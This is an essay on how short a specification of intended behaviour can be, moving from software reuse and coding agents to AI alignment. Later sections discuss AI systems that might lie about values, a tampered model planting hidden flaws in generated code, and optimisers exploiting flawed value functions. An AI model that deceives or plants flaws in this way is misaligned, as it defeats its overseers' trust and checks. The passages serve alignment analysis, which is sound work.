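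To see why entropy is a lower limit, let l be the length of the code for a request with probability p. The codes have to mark their own endings, so the numbers 2⁻ˡ add up to at most one, as they did for the programs in Levin's universal search. The entropy minus the average length is the sum of p · log₂(2⁻ˡ / p). Since log₂ z is at most (z − 1) / ln 2 for every positive z, this sum is at most

(sum of 2⁻ˡ − sum of p) / ln 2

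The probabilities add up to exactly one, so the result is zero or negative, and the average length is at least the entropy.

Knowledge shared by the customer and the company reduces the entropy. If the company knows that a customer is a bank, and banks make only the two rarest kinds of request, equally often, one bit is enough. In general, the expected length of a request is at least H(T | C), the average entropy of the intention T once both sides know the context C. This bound assumes that different intentions need different programs, because the same text can serve two kinds of customer if one program would satisfy both.

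The bound applies only to the average length of a request. The most common request takes one bit, even if the program that fulfils it has a million lines. Requests are longer on average when the expected probabilities are wrong. If the four kinds turn out to be equally common, the codes above average 2.25 bits, although two would be enough. The extra quarter of a bit is the relative entropy between the real probabilities and the expected ones.

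### How much code can a library replace?

Todd Veldhuizen applied Shannon's theorem to software reuse in 2005. His paper *Software Libraries and Their Reuse* argues that how much reuse is possible depends mainly on how varied the programs in a field are. Some engineers at the time hoped that better tools and a "culture of reuse" would let programmers assemble applications from large ready-made components.

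Veldhuizen assumes that the programs people in a field set out to write follow a probability distribution. Each program is compiled and initially uses no library. Let E(s) be the entropy of this distribution for programs of up to s bits. The field's entropy parameter H is the highest value that E(s)/s keeps coming close to as s grows. (The printed definition divides by the number of such programs, but the argument requires dividing by s.) The programs are very similar if H is near 0, while almost any program is as likely as any other if H is near 1.

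If we fix a library and rewrite every program to use it, we can recover each original by replacing the library calls with the code they refer to, so the rewritten program is an encoding of the original. By Shannon's theorem, the average length of these encodings is at least E(s), however large the library is. For infinitely many sizes s, E(s) is close to H · s, which is at least H times the average length of the original programs. So for those sizes, the library saves on average at most about a fraction 1 − H of the code.

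At this step the paper states E(s) ≤ H · s, but a lower limit on length needs the opposite inequality. The argument works at sizes where E(s) and H · s are nearly equal. At other sizes the programs may be more alike, which would allow more reuse.

Veldhuizen uses the limit to criticise general targets, such as a rule that effective organisations reuse 70 percent of their code. A field can reach that figure only if its H is 0.3 or less. Building programs mostly from components a thousand times as large as the code that connects them would require an H of about 0.001.

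A library could come close to the limit by containing every possible program, with the shortest names for the most likely ones, but Veldhuizen calls this construction wildly impractical. He also proves that no finite library can reach the limit if H is between 0 and 1 and the original programs are already about as short as possible for what they do. As in the SHA-256 example, a library saves at most its own length, which becomes negligible as programs grow, so there are always more useful components to add.

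Veldhuizen extends the theorem to infinite libraries that a program can generate, and concludes that nobody can fully automate the discovery of useful components. The conclusion assumes that programs are individually incompressible but similar enough for an ideal library to shorten them by a fixed fraction. No program can calculate how probable each program is in such a field. If one could, a short decoder containing it could rebuild typical programs from much shorter codes, so they wouldn't be incompressible. Real programs often contain a lot of redundant text, so little follows from the theorem about whether a machine can find good components for them.

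### Reuse on three Unix systems

Veldhuizen also collected data from three Unix installations:

| System | Program files and shared libraries | Components |
|---|---|---|
| SuSE Linux | 12,136 | 455,716 |
| SunOS | 23,774 | 110,306 |
| Mac OS X | 2,334 | 37,677 |

On each system, Veldhuizen counted the references to each subroutine in the files and ranked the subroutines by that number. The n-th most popular one gets roughly 1/n as many references as the first. This is Zipf's law, which also describes how often people use different words. The Linux figures are the most reliable, because he disassembled the programs and included individual machine instructions. For the other two systems, he began the ranking at 50 to allow for the missing instructions. Without this adjustment, their curves start out flat.

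If the Linux counts followed 1/n exactly, the most popular hundredth of the components would receive about two thirds of all references, so auditors could cover most references by checking a few thousand components. The remaining third would be spread over 450,000 others. The number of different components grows roughly as the 0.8th power of the amount of code examined, so ten times as much code contains about six times as many.

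Veldhuizen attributes the 1/n curve to programmers trying to write as little code as possible. The data fit that account, but they don't test the limit of 1 − H, because he never measured H. He says H can't be calculated from first principles except in toy cases, and hopes somebody might estimate it.

Estimating H would be difficult because most large programs exist only once, so we can infer almost nothing about their probability. The distribution of programs also changes when libraries do. Once a library lets people draw a chart in one line, they write more programs with charts. The limit would still hold for the new distribution, but H would be less intrinsic to the field than Veldhuizen suggests.

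A more serious problem is that the distribution is over programs rather than intentions. Prechelt's 80 programs for the phone-number task all served the same request. If they were equally likely, it would take 6.3 bits to identify one, but a user who would accept any of them needs none of those bits. H therefore includes differences that don't matter to users. Someone who only needs a program that does the job may be able to save much more than a fraction 1 − H.

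### Coding agents and a 926-word specification

A coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and change code, gives its users this option. The model was trained on many standards, libraries and existing programs, so it provides far more shared context than any library. The request only has to distinguish the program the user wants from the others the model would be likely to produce.

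*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) illustrates how short a specification can be when a language model implements it. A language model wrote a 926-word specification of a coding agent, covering the command line, the handling of conversations and errors, and the loop in which the agent calls tools and reads the results. Monperrus gave it to Claude Code with a one-line instruction to implement it in a single Python file, and the resulting agent worked without any edits. He then gave the new agent the same specification and instruction, and it wrote another working agent. He checked both programs by hand against the specification.

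Compiler writers have long used their compilers to compile themselves, and Monperrus presents his experiment as the equivalent for coding agents. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because engineers who compile a compiler with itself can repeat the process and check that two generations are identical byte for byte. Monperrus's two agents only satisfy the same fairly loose specification, and he doesn't claim that they behave alike in other respects.

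He concludes that engineers should treat the specification as the lasting product and the code as something they can regenerate at any time. But given the same 926 words, earlier and smaller models produce programs with syntax errors or the wrong behaviour, so the more capable models must supply information that the specification lacks. A self-contained version of the specification would have to include such a model, with at least billions of bits of parameters. The text itself is only 5,600 characters, at about six characters a word.

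Monperrus leaves open whether the method works for specifications of 10,000 or 100,000 words. He cites StrongDM's Attractor project as evidence that longer specifications remain manageable. Attractor's specification has about 34,900 words, and the company publishes it without an implementation.

### Measuring a shared context in bits

*Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) measures how many bits different kinds of shared context save. A sender and a receiver share a task description, a language model and some tools, and an object's length is the number of bits the sender still has to transmit. The better the model predicts the object, the fewer bits the sender needs.

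| What the sender transmits | What the two sides also share | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess move | A list of the legal moves | 9.83 | 6.55 |
| The hidden parts of a protein | A similar protein as a template | 200.65 | 116.80 |
| The answer to a question | Relevant documents | 24.46 | 6.17 |
| The answer to a question | Irrelevant documents | 24.46 | 21.52 |

In the chess experiment, all the compression came from the rules of chess. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so specifying one takes about 5.1 bits if all are treated as equally likely. The method needed 6.55 bits, so the small language model's preferences among legal moves made the result worse.

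Relevant documents shortened the answers to all 100 questions. Irrelevant ones shortened 76 answers, perhaps because they were about similar topics, and lengthened the other 24. A misleading shared context therefore adds bits, as do wrong expectations about the four kinds of request.

Another experiment varied how closely the receiver's copy of a short story had to match the original. Reproducing the exact text took 445.5 bits on average. A summary from which the receiver could generate an acceptable retelling took 127.5 bits, after a search through 64 candidates. Qin and Zhang then required the retelling to preserve more, starting with only the characters and eventually adding the conflict, events and ending. As they did so, the number of bits rose towards the number needed for the exact text. The experiments are small, and a language model judged the stories.

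None of the experiments involved writing programs, but the same accounting applies to a request for code. Qin and Zhang point out that a short message can describe an object that contains a lot of information, because much of that information is in the system that both sides share.

### When prose becomes longer than code

Users who want a very particular result can't leave as much to shared context. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend argue in *Position* (2026) that for sufficiently specific tasks, a natural-language description can't be shorter than the code or other formal output.

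Their argument starts with the output Y that a user has in mind, whose entropy is H(Y). The specificity σ of the task is the least information about Y that an output must carry to be acceptable with high probability. It is zero if any output will do, and H(Y) if only Y itself is acceptable. Writing the output directly costs H(Y) + R bits, where R is the redundancy of the formal language. Describing it in prose costs at least σ + Δ bits. Δ is the relative entropy between the outputs typical of the field and the things people usually describe in natural language. It is the same kind of surcharge as the quarter of a bit in the example of the four requests. Prose can therefore be shorter only if

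σ < H(Y) + R − Δ

Suppose that H(Y) is 1,000 bits, R is 200 and Δ is 400. The threshold is then 800 bits. A task that needs 300 bits might take 700 bits of prose, compared with 1,200 bits of code. A task that needs 900 bits would take at least 1,300 bits of prose, so the code would be shorter.

The theorem assumes that a shorter text is more efficient and that the first attempt succeeds. Wagner and colleagues say that counting repeated attempts would favour formal languages, while counting the effort of learning a formal language would favour prose. The theorem also requires Δ to be greater than R. Otherwise prose could be shorter even for an exact description, because it would leave out the formal language's redundancy.

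The lower limit for prose can't be right when σ is zero. If any output is acceptable, the user can write nothing, but the formula still requires Δ bits. This extra length should presumably grow with the amount the user describes. If it grows in proportion to σ, the threshold in the example rises from 800 to 857 bits, and the conclusion still holds.

A bigger limitation is that Wagner and colleagues compare prose only with the finished output. A formal specification such as "y is prime and y > x" can leave out as much as an English sentence. The theorem therefore gives a reason to write some programs directly instead of describing them in prose, but it doesn't compare prose with formal specification languages.

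Their clearest example is an image of pure noise, 250 pixels square. It contains 1.5 million bits, so a description at five bits a character would need 300,000 characters, about the length of a novel. They also cite a study in which people using the image generator Midjourney wrote longer and more complex prompts as they tried to get the picture they wanted. The users also learned which words the model responds to, such as "4k" and "artstation", which reliably improved the results whatever the words normally mean.

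### Symphony and the argument over detailed specifications

The same disagreement arose over a real piece of software, OpenAI's Symphony. InfoQ's *OpenAI Open-Sources Symphony, a SPEC.md for Autonomous Coding Agent Orchestration* (2026) explains that Symphony takes tasks from an issue tracker, gives each one to its own coding agent and leaves a person to review the results. In *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) recall that before building Symphony, their team had decided to build an internal tool with no human-written code. OpenAI encourages users to give the Symphony specification to a coding agent and ask for an implementation in any language.

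Gabriella Gonzalez's post on Haskell for all argues against two beliefs that she attributes to people who promote this way of working. They believe that a specification is simpler than the code, and that writing one takes more thought than writing code. Against the first belief, she argues that the Symphony document already reads like code. Part of it deliberately repeats the configuration settings so that a coding agent can implement them quickly. Against the second, she argues that companies adopt specifications to save time and so have no incentive to think them through, and that the Symphony document reads as if an AI wrote it.

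Gonzalez's figure of one sixth for the length of the Symphony specification relative to the Elixir code depends on what one counts. A reader of Haskell for all counted the lines in the whole repository and reported on the programmers' forum Lobsters that it had 3,388 lines of Markdown, the format of the specification and other documents, and 16,063 lines of Elixir, a ratio of about one fifth. Lossless Group's *Symphony*, a later profile of the project, gives 2,169 lines for the specification alone, which would be about a seventh of the same Elixir code.

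Gonzalez's Haskell version failed the test task of creating an empty git repository. She takes the failure as evidence that the document isn't precise enough, but a single attempt can't rule out that the document was precise and the agent failed to follow it. Her other example, the widely used data format YAML, shows that mistakes in following a specification can matter as much as gaps in it. YAML has a very detailed specification and a public set of tests, but most programs that read it still don't fully conform.

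In several replies, readers distinguish what a program does from how fast it does it. One notes that the JavaScript specification is precise enough for projects to derive a working interpreter from it. But it doesn't explain how to reclaim unused memory, which is one of the hardest parts of a fast JavaScript engine. It also describes some data structures as simple lists, although real engines have to use something faster. Another reader wrote a detailed specification, had an agent build a prototype from it, cleaned up the code and ended up with a program shorter than the specification. This can easily happen if the specification is loose or wordy.

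Other programmers object that most users don't need so much detail. Somebody who asks for a to-do list app would be happy with any good one, so a loose specification of a dozen words may be enough. The usual answer is that people who are happy with any to-do list app can already download one for free, and that those who want a new one must want something different and have to describe the difference.

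Both observations follow from the average-case bound. A request has to state how the user's wishes differ from what the agent would do anyway. For a common app this may be almost nothing, while an unusual business may have hundreds of rules that no model could guess. Gonzalez is right about software for the unusual business, if its owners care about every rule.

### Checking what the text leaves out

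A short request can leave out a detail because the user doesn't care about it or expects the reader to fill it in correctly. Wagner and colleagues distinguish these cases and add a third, in which users discover what they want only after seeing a result. The text of the request is the same in all three cases.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user may expect 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of the 2. Another may want every repeated number removed, which leaves 1, 3, 4. A typical language model produces code for the first meaning. One more bit in the request would have distinguished the two meanings, but a user who has only one in mind doesn't know that the bit is missing.

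We can describe the auditor's remaining work with the conditional complexity K(f | s, b), where f is the behaviour of the generated program, s is the request and b is everything the auditor already knows. This is the amount of information about f that the auditor can't get from s and b. It is close to zero for an auditor who could predict every choice the model made. Other auditors have to inspect the choices they care about or accept them on trust.

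*The Specification Spectrum* points out that programmers have always trusted libraries after reading a short introduction and a few function descriptions, without checking thousands of lines of code. But a library's code is fixed and available, so one person can inspect it for everyone. A language model's defaults aren't listed anywhere. They appear only in the programs it writes, and may change with the next version. Monperrus recommends fixing the model's version, recording every step of the generation and treating the model as a possible security risk. Someone who tampered with the model could insert a hidden flaw into every program it writes, without leaving any trace in the specifications.

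A proof that the program meets a formal specification would catch such a flaw only if the specification rules it out. Lahiri therefore wants AI systems to translate informal requests into formal specifications that people can check. The specifications range from single tests to complete descriptions from which a tool generates the program. The main difficulty is validating them, because only the user knows what they were supposed to mean.

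TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, asks the user about the choices. It generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and shows the user one of these inputs with a proposed output. The user can answer yes, no or undefined. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84 percent of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40 percent without it.

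Shannon's bound still applies to this method. Each answer is one of three options, so it conveys at most 1.6 bits. If the model couldn't predict any of the tax authority's 500 independent yes-or-no decisions, the authority would have to answer at least 316 such questions. A few questions are enough for a small function with one or two ambiguities, like the benchmark tasks in the study.

TiCoder also has nothing to ask about when every candidate makes the same unstated choice. Monperrus recommends a test with the same problem, which is to give a specification to two engineers or two independent models and compare how the resulting programs behave. A difference reveals an ambiguity in the text, but agreement may only mean that both models learned the same habit, so the user still has to find out whether that habit matches their own.

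Auditing is easier when the shared context is a published document. 3DGen, another system that Lahiri describes, translates the prose of internet standards into a formal language for data formats. A verified tool then turns the result into a program that reads data in that format. The developers have done this for 20 standard network formats. An auditor can compare each formal description with the published text instead of working out what a particular user meant.

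For most programs there is no such document, so the auditor has to read the formal specification and compare it with what people want. *The Specification Spectrum* warns that for a messy real-world application, a complete specification is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. Leaving things out makes the specification shorter, but it also makes an omission easier to miss. Lahiri reports on an AI-written specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which expert reviewers labelled as strong. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats. An empty result always satisfies both conditions. The experts missed this problem, and an automated test found it.

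Lahiri's own specification for the second meaning of "remove duplicates" has a similar gap. It requires the result to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input, and no other numbers. For the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the list 4, 3, 1, 1 meets this requirement, although it contains a duplicate.

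## Intended behaviour with no known short definition: perception and human values

People can often recognise the right output without being able to say what makes it right. Almost anyone can read a handwritten 7, but nobody has written a short formula that separates images of a 7 from all other images. No published document defines the right answers for this task, so a formal specification of it can only be checked against the judgements of people who read the digits.

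The usual test for programs that read digits is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. A table with an answer for every possible image would be too large to store, because 784 pixels with 256 shades each allow 2⁶²⁷² images. The best descriptions known are neural networks, programs that combine the pixel values using thousands of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce errors on labelled examples. The number of parameters times the bits per parameter, plus the length of the code that runs the network, is an upper bound on the complexity of what the network does.

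Yann LeCun and three colleagues compared many such programs in "Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" (1998). Four of them, at 32 bits per parameter, give these bounds:

| Program | Parameters | Bits | Errors on 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 7,850 | 251,200 | 12% |
| LeNet-1 | about 2,600 | 83,200 | 1.7% |
| LeNet-4 | about 17,000 | 544,000 | 1.1% |
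| LeNet-5 | about 60,000 | 1,920,000 | 0.95% |

The code adds a few thousand characters. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits usually reduces accuracy only slightly and would cut the figures to a quarter. The linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixels, is three times as long as LeNet-1 and makes seven times as many errors, so a network can be far longer than the minimum for its accuracy. Nobody knows how short a program with LeNet-5's accuracy could be.

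A network can serve as its own specification in the form "y = p(x)", but nobody can read 60,000 numbers and see that they describe digits. A sentence such as "y is the digit most people see in x" is readable, but only people can check it. The 10,000 test labels are checkable, but they don't constrain the output for any other image. If the images arrive in a known order, a program can pass the test by storing the labels in about 33,000 bits. This is less than LeNet-1 takes, but the program can't recognise digits. The test is evidence about a network only because its makers kept the test images out of the training.

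A description can also refer to the training data. The 60,000 training images take up about 47 megabytes, far more than any of the networks. But once both sides have the images, a training script of perhaps a hundred lines is enough to produce a good network.

### How much a tolerated error saves

All four programs make mistakes, and among the three LeNets the longer ones make fewer. Rate-distortion theory describes this exchange between length and error. Claude Shannon developed it for averages over a random source, and Nikolai Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi studied a version for individual objects in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*. Fix a way of measuring how far an object y is from the object x that we want. The algorithmic rate-distortion function of x is then

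r(δ) = the smallest K(y), over all y whose distance from x is at most δ

When δ = 0, r(δ) is K(x). As δ grows, more objects qualify, so r(δ) can only fall or stay the same. The tolerance δ loosens an exact specification, and r(δ) is the complexity of the simplest acceptable object.

The 2,048-bit tables from the first section show how much a tolerance for errors can save. If up to 20 bits may be wrong, one description serves for about 2¹⁵⁹ tables, namely all those that differ from its own in at most 20 places. Covering all 2²⁰⁴⁸ tables therefore takes at least 2¹⁸⁸⁹ descriptions, and nearly all tables still need close to 1,889 bits. With 102 wrong bits, or 5 percent, the figure falls to about 1,470. If half the bits may be wrong, one bit is enough, because either the table of all zeros or the table of all ones is right in at least half the places.

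For a particular table the saving can look quite different. Take the AES S-box and flip 20 bits at random. An exact description of the damaged table needs under 1,300 bits for the rule and roughly 159 more to locate the flipped bits. If we allow 20 errors, the rule alone is enough. The shortest description within that tolerance then gives the original table, so shortening the description also removes the noise. K is uncomputable, so de Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, replaced it with the output length of ordinary compressors. They observed good denoising on several kinds of objects, although their search for the best approximation was slow.

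Human labels for digits presumably contain both a pattern and some noise, such as arbitrary decisions about scrawls that could be a 4 or a 9. A tolerance of one percent lets a network leave out much of the noise. However, the theory does not specify which distance measure to use. A program with a one percent error rate could be failing on a few unreadable scrawls or on every 7 with a bar through it. To distinguish these cases, the measure has to include what people care about, which may be the part of the specification that nobody can write down.

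### The argument that values are complex

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used Kolmogorov complexity to argue that no short goal for an AI can capture what people want. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), he imagined a device that grants wishes literally. Someone wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and an explosion throws her out. The wish left out that she should live, and a wish for her life would still leave out her health. Yudkowsky granted that a finite message could describe all the judgements a person would make, but added that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small". In "Value Is Fragile" (2009), he argued that a future that kept every human value except boredom might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever.

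We can set out the argument like this:

1. People value many things, and these do not all reduce to one, such as happiness.
2. Any complete description of what they value is therefore long.
3. A short goal must leave out or misstate something they value.
4. A powerful system that pursues such a goal will sacrifice what the goal leaves out.

It follows that a short goal given to a powerful system will probably lead to a bad outcome.

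Human values are varied, but variety alone does not imply a long description. The sixty-four constants of SHA-256 look unrelated, yet two lines of Python generate them all. Some philosophers believe that a single principle underlies every moral judgement. Their principles are short partly because they use words such as "happiness" without defining them, and a program that detected happiness in a physical description of the world might be very long. This supports the view that values are complex but does not prove it. If the complexity is large, Chaitin's theorem implies that nobody could prove it. Further evidence is that people have searched for a short rule for a very long time without agreeing on one.

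A short goal must leave something out if the specification has to be exact. A loose specification can be much shorter, and Yudkowsky's own minimum requirement is loose. In a later essay he explained that by alignment he did not mean perfect agreement with human values, and that current techniques could not even deliver a machine that would not kill literally everyone. A machine that does nothing meets this requirement and is simple to specify, so the lower bound places little constraint on it. A goal that also makes the machine useful needs more text, but it may still need much less than a specification of all human values.

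Whether omitting a value from a system's goal leads to disaster depends on how values combine and on how far the system pursues its goal. Suppose a system divides 100 units of resources between two things that people value, but its goal mentions only one. If it maximises that goal, the other thing gets nothing. If the worth of the result is the product of the two amounts, it falls from a possible 2,500 to zero. If the worth is their sum, it is 100 however the system divides the units, so the omission does no harm. Yudkowsky's examples resemble the product, since a life without health or without any variety seems to lose most of its worth. A system that stops once it has 40 units of the first thing, and leaves the rest to people, does far less damage than one that takes everything.

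Yudkowsky also suggested that small changes to an exact description of worthwhile happiness would quickly destroy its value. Whether they would depends on how the description is written. Changing one character of the rule for the AES S-box usually ruins the whole table, whereas slightly changing one of LeNet-5's parameters has almost no effect on its answers. A description of values encoded as a neural network might therefore survive small random changes, even if a short formula would not.

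### What the genome can and cannot limit

The information that builds a person might give an upper bound on the complexity of human values. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Ray Kurzweil used this calculation in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to argue that the design of the brain is simpler than the brain itself, and estimated that compression would reduce the genome to between 30 and 100 megabytes. Innate human values must come from this information, which also helps to build the liver, the immune system and the rest of the body.

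The calculation gives a valid bound on conditional complexity. Given a fertilised egg and a womb, which read the genome and carry out its instructions, the innate part of a person needs at most 6 billion bits. Otherwise, the description must also include the egg and the womb, or enough physics and chemistry to simulate them. Either could make it much longer, and the simulation would be far too slow to use. At 40 characters a line, 6 billion bits (750 megabytes) is about 19 million lines, so even this bound allows a specification too long for anyone to review.

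A more serious objection is that adults' values also depend on what has happened to them. Nobody is born with an opinion about privacy or a preference for a particular religion. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over thirty years of waking life, that is about 790 terabytes, roughly a million times the size of the genome. But Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986, from experiments on learning and forgetting, that people retain only about a billion bits over a lifetime, or 125 megabytes. On his estimate, the genome and a lifetime's memories together would fit into less than a gigabyte, although memory tests may not measure much of what an upbringing does to a person's character.

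The genome limits what people share at birth, and a limit for an adult depends on a figure that is uncertain by a factor of millions. Neither limit supports the claim that values are complex, because an upper bound is consistent with any smaller number. But they do suggest that values, even if complex, may fit in an ordinary computer's storage.

### Pointing to people or to a model

The digit networks suggest one reply to Yudkowsky's argument, which is that a specification of values could refer to something that already contains them, as the training script refers to the labelled images. MIRI itself made this comparison in its 2017 technical agenda. It argued that directly programming a rule that finds cats in pictures is implausibly difficult, but that people can specify a system that learns to find them, and a system might learn human intentions in the same way. An article on the wiki Arbital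 supposed that a function that works out human values from evidence could have a much lower complexity than the values themselves, but added that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a function had failed almost immediately.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, separates the problem of obtaining an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from the problem of making an AI system care about maximising that function. He claims that MIRI's researchers used to treat both as hard, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had since come close to solving the first. People could describe an outcome to the model, ask whether it was good and usually get a sensible answer. He concludes that complexity of value rules out only very naive approaches, such as writing the whole function by hand.

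Several people in or around MIRI disagreed. They replied that the argument was never that an AI system would fail to understand values, since a superintelligence could obviously read about them. They said the hard part was always making the system act on them. Barnett accepts that distinction, but says a function people can query is more than private understanding, because a system that merely understands values might lie or stay silent when asked. The dispute was partly about what Yudkowsky had meant in 2007, and he later added a note to the essay on wishes saying it concerned the algorithmic complexity of values. One reviewer on LessWrong found this reading implausible. Another thought Barnett's post was extremely important but that the discussion had made essentially no progress. In his own review a year later, Barnett restated his main claim in terms of behaviour, saying that language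 models usually do what users mean instead of following their words to a destructive extreme.

Barnett's observation is compatible with the claim that values are complex, because a language model with billions of parameters is itself a very long description. The observation does undermine the inference that a long description must be out of reach, because training can produce one without anyone having to write it. An auditor benefits less, because the short specification "do what the model rates highly" still requires trust in the model.

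The auditor can test the model on sample questions, as LeCun's group tested its networks on new images. But a good average on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how the model will do on cases that a powerful optimiser picks because the model rates them highly. In "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that a network trained on MNIST would rate most highly, and found some that looked like static to people but that the network assigned to a particular digit with 99.99 percent confidence. The same could happen with a function that rates outcomes. Some of Barnett's critics made a related point, that a goal has to be more exact the harder a system optimises for it. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand much better than human judgement. That standard seems fair for a system that carries out everyday requests, but much less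 so for one that searches millions of plans for the one with the top rating.

### When the shortest description is not the person

We could refer directly to a person, without a language model in between, by recording many of their answers, finding the shortest program that reproduces the record, and defining the answer to any new question as that program's output. This uses Kolmogorov complexity to pick out the person. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examined what could go wrong with definitions that rely on it.

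Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, points out that the shortest program that reproduces a record of a person's answers might simulate the whole universe. A detailed model of one brain could take trillions of bits. If the universe is deterministic and has simple laws and a simple starting state, a short program can simulate all of it, and the record is somewhere in the output. Finding the record takes few bits, since about 820 are enough to point to any spot the size of the Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres, far smaller than an atom) at any moment in the history of the observable universe. The program would reproduce the record perfectly, but we could not identify any part of it as the person or ask it a new question without changing the universe it simulates.

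The hazard depends on the universe being deterministic. If chance events affect the record, a program that simulates the universe also has to contain their results, and a model of the brain alone might be shorter. A limit on running time, as in K^t, would also exclude a simulation of the universe, but it would admit only models that are fast enough.

Christiano's other cases involve beings with more computing power than the person. If such a being simulates the person, it can work out in advance how the experiment will go. It may also be able to alter the person's surroundings, and so determine the recorded answers without the person noticing. An agent that realises somebody is using its behaviour as a definition has a reason to shape that behaviour. Christiano thought that other complexity measures or models of computation might remove some of these hazards, but saw no easy way to remove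 them all. No engineer has met these cases, but they matter for definitions that are meant to hold under any amount of optimisation, because the quality of such a definition depends on the program it picks out.

Four months later he published a goal of this kind anyway. In outline, it defines the value of an outcome as whatever a mathematically described person would conclude after thinking for a very long time with the help of an enormous computer. The definition can be short because it leaves the person to work out the values, but nobody could ever run it. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) wrote that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but that it was not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

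### Separating values from mistakes

A perfect record of what a person does would not be enough to determine what the person wants, because people procrastinate, misjudge risks and buy things they regret. An AI system meant to serve their values has to separate the goals behind their behaviour from the errors in it, and one might hope that the simplest way to do this is the right one.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this hope fails. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The pair fits the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. Any reward function can fit, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores its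 input and always produces π.

Suppose a person always chooses tea over coffee. Three absurd accounts of this fit perfectly:

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | always outputs "tea" |
| 1 | 0 | picks the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | picks the lowest reward |

The accounts describe someone who wants nothing, someone who never makes a mistake and someone who always does what they like least. A friend might explain the behaviour better by saying that the person prefers coffee but has an exaggerated fear of sleeping badly.

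To show that the absurd accounts are also among the simplest, take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits. A short program can run p on R to obtain the behaviour π. Another short program can turn π into any of the three absurd pairs, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Hence

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c

where c covers these few operations. It is small in any reasonable language, although one could design a language that hides the friend's account in a single letter. The same method shows that replacing R with −R, and p with a planner that first reverses its input, changes the complexity by at most c. So simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. If we know nothing about the planner, the possible damage is large. Whatever policy an AI system follows, there is a reward function that fits the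 observations and for which the system's loss is at least half the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the accounts people would accept as reasonable are considerably more complex than the absurd ones. In support, they observe that a reasonable account has to quantify every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate or wine. They also note that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and sometimes within one person from one day to the next.

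The comparison with the damaged AES table fails here because human errors are systematic. Allowing a few errors recovered the original table because the flipped bits had no pattern, so including them would have made the description longer. A short description of someone's behaviour can include their errors with little added length, and it need not separate them from the person's goals.

The missing information has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call it normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which goals are plausible and what counts as a mistake. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share many of these assumptions, and a specification could refer to them. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not show how long the assumptions would be if someone wrote them out. It also does not apply to the simplest form of Barnett's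 proposal, which asks a model for its judgement without trying to infer hidden goals. But a model that copies human judgements also copies the mistakes in them, unless somebody specifies which ones to correct.

### The cost of reaching agreement

If people cannot write their values down, they might convey them to an AI system in conversation. Nayebi (2025) asked how many bits such a conversation must take in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. In the model, N agents, some human and some artificial, must agree on M objectives. Each objective is a function that gives every possible state of the world a number between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information, and exchange messages until, with high probability, any two agents' expectations of each objective differ by at most ε.

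The published version, Nayebi (2026), *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves that there are objectives and starting beliefs for which any method of communication needs at least a fixed multiple of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. The agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message without errors, so the bound does not come from human weakness. For two agents, 10 objectives and ε = 0.01, the expression is about 266 with logarithms to base 2. A thousand objectives make it a hundred times larger.

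The bound also grows with the number of states D if the agents' initial information has a particular structure, each message can shift the odds only by a limited factor, and the agents first bring their beliefs into line by a specific method. The number of bits is then at least a constant multiple of M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. D can be extremely large for a realistic task.

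Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable and that developers should agree on a small set of objectives. The general bound supports this only in part. It grows in proportion to M, the number of objectives, so the bound for a thousand values is a thousand times the bound for one, which may be manageable. It becomes prohibitive when there is an enormous number of separate objectives, for instance one for each state of the world. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and does not show that human values resemble its hard examples.

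The bound measures how much agents must communicate to agree on an objective, not how long the objective's specification is. The hard objective in the 2025 proof is a scaled sum of numbers that the agents hold privately, which can be defined in one line. If two people each have a secret number, the instruction "take the average" is equally short, but they need to exchange about log₂(1/ε) bits each to know the result to within ε. Conversely, the factory's table of a thousand minimum thicknesses takes 8,000 bits to specify, but two engineers who both have a copy can agree on every entry without sending anything.

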